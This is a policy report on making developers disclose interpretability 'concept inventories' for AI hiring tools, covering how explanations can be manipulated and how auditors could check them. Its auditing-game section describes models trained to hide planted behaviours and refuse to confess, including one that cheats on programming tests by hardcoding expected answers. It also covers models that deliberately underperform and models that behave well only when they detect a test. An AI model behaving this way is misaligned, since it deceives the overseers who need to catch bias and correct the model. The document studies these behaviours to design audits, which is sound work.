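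The bank can choose among explanations because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. The bank can vary the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the data the method compares the applicant with. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 explanations for each person, each describing what would have had to be different for that person to get the loan. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even where their predictions agreed. An examiner has to query the model to check that an explanation relates to it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the examiner would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model directly for discrimination.

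Their argument is about explanations of single decisions, and only part of it applies to inventories. A developer has the same four choices, and a model's activations have no single correct breakdown into concepts. The argument is strong against an inventory that only lists labels, but weaker against one that lists measured effects. An entry that gives a direction and its measured effect is a claim about thousands of applications, which another team can check by repeating the measurement. An inventory can also still be useful when direct testing is possible. Matched résumés are probably the better test for sex discrimination, but a model that recognises tests could behave well on them, and the examiner would then need to know about the concept "this is a test".

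Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models that are interpretable by design, but they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. The hiring tool whose score for clear writing contained hidden information about sex is a reason to be cautious about that expectation.

### Choosing the run, the settings and the layers

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to get a more convenient explanation from an unchanged model: switching methods, changing a method's settings, and rerunning a method that involves chance. They compare different algorithms' explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Eight algorithms found an explanation, and only one explanation changed the applicant's sex. It also changed all 13 other characteristics, so it is poor evidence of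 discrimination. Still, a bank that wanted to avoid mentioning sex could have used any of the other seven.

Goethals and colleagues also cite research finding that most developers choose between explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. An honest developer's choice may therefore look no better justified than a dishonest one's.

A developer may be able to keep a concept out of its published dictionary just by retraining the dictionary. Suppose a feature for "woman" appears in 70 percent of training runs. A developer that trained five dictionaries would have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one without it. A developer that trained only one dictionary could honestly publish it even if the feature happened to be missing, but training five and choosing the one without the feature would be dishonest. A rule could prevent this by naming the random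 seeds in advance and requiring the results from all of them.

A developer could also choose which layers to report. Anthropic studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was an ordinary research choice. But a developer that had examined every layer could report only an early one, where the screening model represents "netball" but not yet "woman". The rule could specify which layers to report, as fractions of the model's depth, and require the developer to disclose which others it had examined.

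### One feature, two labels

Suppose a feature in the screening model activates on words such as "she" and "female", and on clubs whose members are mostly women. The developer could label it "demographic terms" or "infers sex from club membership".

In general web text, 95 of every 100 passages that activate the feature might contain an explicit demographic word, and five might mention only a club. A judge model given the label "demographic terms" would then identify about 95 of the 100. In job applications without names or pronouns, the proportions could be reversed, and the judge would identify about five. With the other label, the judge would do badly on web text and well on applications.

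A developer that labelled its whole dictionary from web text could honestly have chosen the label "demographic terms". It might also have avoided "infers sex" because a feature's activity on club names does not prove that the model represents sex. But keeping the broad label after seeing the feature respond to netball in real applications would be deceitful. A regulator who searched the inventory for "sex", "woman" or "gender" would miss an entry labelled "demographic terms".

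The rule could require the developer to test labels on text from the task, including near misses, and to use the most specific label that passes. It could also require certain words in labels. For example, if a feature separated women's applications from men's by more than a set margin, its label would have to include "sex".

### Five entries in a million

Suppose an inventory has 1,000,000 entries, five of which affect how the model treats women. If a reader picks 1,000 entries at random, her chance of seeing at least one of the five is:

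1 − (1 − 5/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.5 percent

To have an even chance, she would need to read about 129,000 entries. At a minute each, this would take just over a working year.

A developer could publish a long list in good faith, since dictionaries contain millions of features and publishing only a few hundred would draw complaints about omissions. It would be deceitful, however, to pad the list with near-duplicates or to withhold a shortlist that the developer's own engineers use. Shen and colleagues expect similar behaviour with training data, where a company could comply by listing thousands of sources in no meaningful order.

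A developer could also reveal little by over-reporting. After a labelling law covered sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise state that its model "may use" every protected characteristic in every task. This would be legally safe, but an applicant would learn nothing from it, so each entry needs to include a measured effect on the model's output.

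If the developer had to rank its entries by their effect on interview rates, the five that matter should appear near the top. They might not if the dictionary had split the concept into many narrow features. Suppose 40 features each change women's interview rate by 0.1 percentage points. Their combined effect could be 4 points, but none would reach a reporting threshold of half a point. The developer should also neutralise related features together and report the joint effect.

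### Tuning to the score and updating the model

A rule with a pass mark is supposed to make developers improve their lists until they pass. A developer is being deceitful if it raises its score in ways it knows don't improve the list. It matters a lot who chooses the measure, because pass rates can differ widely between measures. Mahale required each combination of settings to produce a circuit that reached a set level on one of four measures. On the most lenient measure, 99.7 percent of combinations did so, compared with 22 percent on the strictest. Mahale also cites work showing that scores on two of the four can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

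Leaving sensitive characteristics out of an explanation can even improve its score. Hinns and colleagues generated explanations for a model, both with and without allowing changes to characteristics such as sex. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average, which researchers usually count as better. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a developer has been candid. The rule should name the measure, and the regulator should calculate it on applications the developer has not seen.

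Developers also update their models for ordinary reasons, such as fixing errors, so an accurate inventory can soon be out of date. A developer would be acting in bad faith if it filed just before a change it knew would alter important entries, or described a version few customers used. A developer could also use an update to hide something. Goethals and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned a neural network to conceal discrimination from explanation methods.

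An inventory could identify the model version it describes by including a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. After each update, the developer could repeat the tests for the most important entries and file again if any effect had changed by more than a set amount.

### Who chooses the method?

Goethals and colleagues want governments to consult the people affected and then decide which explanation method should be used in each situation. Until then, they would require providers to disclose the explanation methods and settings they use.

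A fixed specification helps only if it covers the choices that matter, and these can be hard to guess. In Mahale's experiment, the way an analyst disabled components, combined with the altered text used to do it, explained 79 percent of the variation in circuit size. Yet standardising how analysts disable components reduced the share of pairs with different statements only from 73 to 70 percent. Specifications also become outdated. A law written in early 2024 might have prescribed sparse autoencoders, which soon disappointed Google DeepMind's researchers. The technical details therefore belong in guidance that a regulator can revise.

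Pre-registration lets the developer make the choices, but only before it sees the results. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and recorded later departures from the plan with their dates. A developer could similarly register its layers, seeds, training text and test applications with the regulator.

Unlike a scientist waiting for data, the developer already has the model, so it could try many plans in private and register the one with the most favorable result. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance, and point out that rerunning the declared procedure cannot rule it out. In one of their examples, a provider claims to follow a neutral rule but secretly avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases fit the claim, but an auditor who checks 100 finds eight that do not. A regulator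 could make trying plans in private less useful by drawing the seeds and test applications at random after the developer has registered its plan.

The regulator could instead produce the list itself. Bordt and colleagues stress that the examiner should design and run the tests, because the system's creator has no interest in revealing discrimination. The developer would then control only the model. But the regulator would need access, computing power and specialist staff. Shen and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent in food labeling. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled foods misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it and the Department of Agriculture still abandoned random sampling as a way to check labels. For hiring, it would probably be cheaper if the regulator chose the concepts, the applications and the measure, and the developer ran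 the tests.

### The incentive not to look

A developer that searches harder will find more that it has to disclose, and rejected applicants could use those findings in court. Shen and colleagues see the same problem in California's AB 2013, where describing training data honestly can invite copyright and privacy lawsuits. The penalty for breaking the disclosure rule is at most $2,500 per violation, so a developer might rationally prefer not to comply.

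Economists and lawyers have studied this incentive in other industries. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) model firms that can investigate the dangers of their own products. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms already know, but firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavorable findings. *Choosing Ignorance*, an article in the *Cornell Law Review*, describes a similar problem with toxic products. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by doing no safety research, and doing it may produce evidence for the people suing them.

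Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault. Such liability could affect whether a vendor searches for bias. Suppose a search for sex bias costs $1 million, has a one-in-five chance of finding it, and fixing it costs another $1 million. Searching then costs $1.2 million on average. If the vendor only has to disclose what it knows, not searching costs nothing. If it must pay $10 million for any discrimination, whether or not it knew, not searching costs $2 million on average, so the search is worthwhile. But if applicants could prove only one case in ten, the $2 million would fall to $200,000, and the vendor would again save money by not searching.

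American housing law shows that a rule limited to known facts can still do some good. According to EPA's *Lead-Based Paint Disclosure Rule*, sellers and landlords of most homes built before 1978 must disclose "any known information" about lead paint, but they don't have to test for it. Zhao (2017), in *Environmental Regulation, Pollution, and Public Health*, found that the law led landlords to remove or control more lead and lowered blood lead levels among children in rented homes. However, a home buyer who distrusts the seller can also pay for an inspection, while a job applicant cannot inspect the employer's model.

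The American rule on conflict minerals requires companies to ask where the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products came from, because armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo profit from these minerals. In certain cases, companies must then investigate further. *Conflict Minerals*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimates that 62 percent of the companies that did so in 2023 could not determine the source. The GAO's earlier estimates were 67 percent for 2015 (GAO 2016) and 53 percent for 2022, so there has been no clear improvement. The initial inquiries seem to have worked better. The share of all companies unable to determine the country of origin fell from 67 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2018, according to FreightWaves' *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*.

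These figures do not prove that companies chose ignorance, since GAO also blames smuggling. But the rule gives companies a financial reason to say they could not tell, because a company that declares its products "conflict free" must pay for an independent audit, according to FreightWaves. The developer of a hiring model would have a stronger reason to claim ignorance, because it could face lawsuits if it discovered sex discrimination, whereas a company that discovers its minerals financed armed groups only has to report it, according to *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

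A rule on inventories would therefore need to require a minimum search. For example, it could make the developer test named layers for a representation of the applicant's sex, using a procedure shown to detect it when an application states it. An entry of "not found" would count only after such a search. Lower fines for developers that find, report and fix a bias themselves would also encourage them to look, but applicants already harmed should still be able to claim compensation.

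## How would an auditor check the disclosure?

A duty to search means little unless someone outside the company can check that the developer searched properly and reported what it found. An auditor would first confirm that she is examining the model customers use. She would then rerun the developer's method, test a random sample of labels, intervene on the most important entries, and look for concepts missing from the list. She would repeat this work when the model changes.

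These steps need different levels of access. If the auditor can see only answers, she can send applications to the screening tool and read its marks, as any customer can. Through a restricted interface, she can also have the developer's computers return activations or run the model with an edit, without holding the weights herself. With full white-box access, she can run any program on the weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, so outsiders can use them on open models but not on the proprietary ones that cause the most concern.

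| Step | Least access that would do | What the developer must also supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the model | Answers only | Cryptographic proofs, explained below |
| Rerun the method | Full white-box access | Code, settings, seeds and training text |
| Test the labels | A restricted interface | The labels and directions |
| Intervene | A restricted interface that allows edits | Its own measurements |
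| Search for omissions | Answers only for odd behaviour, full white-box access for unlisted concepts | Records of failed searches |
| Repeat after updates | The same as for the step repeated | Notice of each change |

### Is this the model that customers use?

A developer could give the auditor one model and serve customers another. A hash of the weights shows whether two files are identical, but not which file the company's servers are running. If the auditor has the weights, she can run some applications through the model herself, send the same ones to the live product and compare the results. But a developer that recognised her applications could route only those to the model she had examined.

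Cryptographic proofs offer a stronger check. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider first commits to a model using a short code, called a commitment, that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider then computes a proof that the reply came from that model. Anyone can test the proof against the commitment, and the test would almost certainly fail if different weights had produced the reply. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing further about the weights.

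Anthropic and its collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a high-end AI chip, then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. At those speeds, 1,000 applications of that length would take about two and a half hours to prove and just under five hours to check.

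Proving every reply would be much harder to justify, because it takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Spot checks would take far less computing. The employer could keep all the tool's replies, and the auditor could later pick 60 at random and demand proofs. If the provider had used a different model for 5 percent of applicants, the auditor would have about a 5 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing every substitution. For this to work, the provider would have to reproduce each reply exactly.

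*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converts a DeepSeek model into a form that supports such proofs, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for language models. FlashProve's designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, meaning that a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. However, Pogorelec notes that the designers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

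All these proofs concern arithmetic. FlashProve could show that a particular model answered "reject" to the netball player's application. A similar system might one day show that the model's activation on her application measured 2.0 along some direction, and that the model answered "interview" once the developer removed that direction. But no proof could show that the direction represents "the applicant is a woman". Every proof would still pass if the developer labelled it "demographic terms". The proofs also don't cover other software that might discard applications before the model reads them.

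### Rerunning the method

The auditor first repeats the developer's procedure with the same code, text and seeds, which should give the same directions. She then repeats it with different seeds to see how many entries depend on the choice of seed. Doing this for every layer of a large model would take a lot of compute, so she could pick a few layers at random after the developer has filed its list.

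Lan and colleagues match common faults in interpretability studies with checks for them. If researchers may have shown only favourable examples, the auditor should test random slices of the data and ask for the negative cases. If a dictionary feature may be inactive on some of the texts it should detect, the auditor should measure its recall, which is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature. For the concept "the applicant is a woman", the auditor would want the recall for netball players as well as for applicants who write "she". Lan and colleagues add that such checklists should only set minimum requirements, because a study can pass one and still be wrong.

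An auditor can also find errors just by recounting the raw data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey about how people used its model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small. An auditor who received only the summary could not have caught the miscount.

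### What do 300 correct labels prove?

Checking every label in a list of a million would take decades by hand, so the auditor draws a random sample. Suppose she checks 300 labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability equals 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent, since a higher rate would produce an error in at least 95 of 100 such samples. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. But a list of a million labels could still contain almost 10,000 wrong ones.

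At five minutes a label, the 300 checks take 25 hours. She would need 30,000 checks without an error, or 2,500 hours, to lower the limit to 100 wrong labels in a million. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every wrong label. If her test passes half of the wrong labels, perhaps because it includes no near misses, 300 checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of 2 percent.

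A random sample is also unlikely to include the few entries a regulator cares about, so the auditor should use it only to judge the list as a whole. She should separately check every entry that could relate to sex. She can find these entries by running matched applications and seeing which features differ.

### Checking the entries that matter

For those entries the auditor repeats the interventions on applications the developer has never seen, using enough of them to tell a real effect from noise. Suppose she takes 1,000 women's applications and replaces each one's value along the direction for sex with the value from a matching man's application. Fifty decisions change from "reject" to "interview" and 30 change the other way, so the interview rate rises by 2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rise runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. With 10,000 applications and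 the same proportions, it narrows to about 1.4 to 2.6 points. A language model can write the extra applications cheaply, although invented ones may differ from real ones.

The auditor should also test entries that the developer marked "no effect", because a developer with something to hide would want her to skip them. She can pick some at random and remove others in groups, in case two features have the same effect and removing only one changes nothing. A restricted interface is enough for these tests if it allows edits, but the developer would see every query and could learn which concepts interested her, then adjust the next version of the model to pass the audit.

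### How many concepts are missing?

To estimate what a list leaves out, an auditor can borrow a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. For an inventory, two teams search the same model independently. Suppose the first finds 10,000 concepts, the second finds 8,000, and 4,000 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's concepts. If it found 40 percent of all the model's concepts too, its 8,000 imply a total of 20,000:

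estimated total = 10,000 × 8,000 / 4,000 = 20,000

found by at least one team = 10,000 + 8,000 − 4,000 = 14,000

missing from both lists = 20,000 − 14,000 = 6,000

This estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same concepts, which is likely if both train dictionaries on similar text and rare concepts seldom get a feature. For example, the model might have 50,000 concepts, of which 20,000 are common and 30,000 are so rare that neither team finds any of them. If the first team finds half of the common concepts and the second independently finds 40 percent, their lists will again contain 10,000 and 8,000 concepts, with 4,000 in common. The formula will again give 20,000, and an auditor could not tell from the two lists that 36,000 concepts are missing from both.

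Missed matches instead make the estimate too high. If the teams share 5,000 concepts but describe 1,000 of them too differently for the auditor to match, she will get an estimate of 20,000 instead of 16,000. The two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, which each had roughly 131,000 features and shared 30 percent of them, would imply a total of about 437,000. Many of the unmatched features might be different ways of dividing up the same information, so this figure shouldn't be read as a count of the model's concepts.

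The auditor can reduce the teams' shared blind spots by giving them different tools and texts. One team could train a dictionary on job applications, while the other questions the model and reads free-text descriptions of its activations. Even then, she should present the result as a rough lower limit. To measure directly what a search misses, she needs a model for which somebody already knows some of the concepts it uses.

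### Auditing games

Researchers create such models by planting a behaviour, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the planted motive was to exploit flaws in the scoring system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. Natural language autoencoders later helped to uncover the same motive.

The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. This is some evidence that deeper access helps auditors, but because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. A regulator with access to the weights alone might not get the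 same benefit.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead and made many more models to audit. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. Then they trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

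The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it could write about 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It always had ordinary chat, and the researchers usually added one more tool. They ran it 16 times for each model and tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
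| The model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most effective tools don't need access to the model's internals. Of the tools that do, activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. On models with planted documents and the milder training against confessing, the five tools that use internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stricter training, which also penalised past confessions, they lowered it by about 4 points.

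The case most like an inventory involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about regulation and criticism of government helped it decide what to ask. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that had no access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, among others, to develop their tools, so all these scores may be inflated.

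A true entry doesn't help an auditor who can't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to known tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the right answer, but the auditing agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. A stronger agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

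These results favour questioning a model before examining its internals, at least for discovering unknown behaviour. They are weaker evidence against inventories, because an auditor can't learn by questioning a model whether a listed direction represents sex. Questioning also fails on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which access to answers alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

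Auditors who can find a planted behaviour may not be able to find a real one. Researchers plant a behaviour through a short burst of training with that one purpose, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A screening model's concept of women, by contrast, comes from its whole training, and a bias based on it could involve many parts of the model. Success also depended on how the researchers planted and hid the behaviour. Across all the tools, the average success rate ranged from 22.2 percent on the hardest type of model to 51.3 percent on the easiest, and nobody knows which type real models resemble.

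The game is also easier than an inventory audit because the agent is told that there is something to find, has to find only one thing, and gets ten guesses. A better test for a disclosure rule would be to plant a dozen biases of different strengths in a copy of the screening model, some tied to rare characteristics, and measure how many the developer's method finds without telling the developer how many there are.

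### After an update

When the developer changes the weights, the hash and the commitment change too, so an auditor can tell that the old results no longer strictly apply. After a small fix, she could check the developer's own repeat tests on some new applications instead of repeating the whole audit, unless an important effect had changed.

An audit of an inventory could easily describe a model that customers no longer used if the audit took as long as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review covered models as they stood on 15 July 2026 and came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

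### Judging what the public cannot see

A developer may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. The directions reveal little to someone without the weights, but the weights, the training text and the details of the method could help a competitor. The usual answer is to let a few outsiders examine the material and publish only their conclusions.

An auditor who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a disclosure can judge whether the public one gives a fair impression. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of both versions.

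That comparison mattered in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

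An outsider can therefore see secret evidence and still publish an unwelcome judgment. But the terms of this review would be too weak for a legal audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. An auditor who checked an inventory this way would read the developer's evidence without running the model. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions, but an applicant's protection shouldn't depend on the developer's restraint.

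Anthropic has since given a METR team much more access, similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A similar arrangement would suit an inventory audit because the auditor could run her own code on the weights without taking a copy away.

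More access led to more redaction. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions and tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its accompanying review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

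A rule on inventories could adopt that right to describe redactions but drop the veto. The auditor might have to keep the directions and the training text secret. But the developer should have no power over the figures she publishes on label errors, effects on interview rates and failed searches, since a competitor would learn very little from them.

Concept audits might be easier to resolve than METR's reviews. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) numbers its claims, but one of them is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which a reviewer can assess only by judgement. If a concept disclosure claims that swapping one direction changes women's interview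 rate by 2 points, the reviewer can measure the change. Cotra's objection still applies to any claim that an inventory is complete.

### Who could do it, and at what cost?

An auditor of inventories needs people who can train dictionaries and run interventions, and people who know employment discrimination well enough to write the test applications. Few organisations have both. Orgad and colleagues say that using interpretability tools requires a deep understanding of models' internals, which people outside the field often lack. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

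METR could probably do the technical half of the audit. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. University groups that already publish on interpretability might also do it, as might a regulator's own staff. The EU's AI Office, for example, has the power to appoint experts. A company that sells interpretability tools would have the skills, but also a reason to approve inventories made with its products.

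For a narrow audit of how one hiring tool treats sex, labour would probably cost much more than computing. Three specialists working for two months would cost $200,000 if each cost $400,000 a year with overheads. The 576 GPU-hours of main training for a natural language autoencoder would cost under $2,000 at $3 an hour. Both rates are assumptions, and rerunning dictionaries for every layer of a frontier model would cost far more.

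Whoever pays the auditor could influence the result. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but a developer that hires its own auditor makes the auditor financially dependent on it. The regulator could instead charge each developer a fee and assign the auditor.
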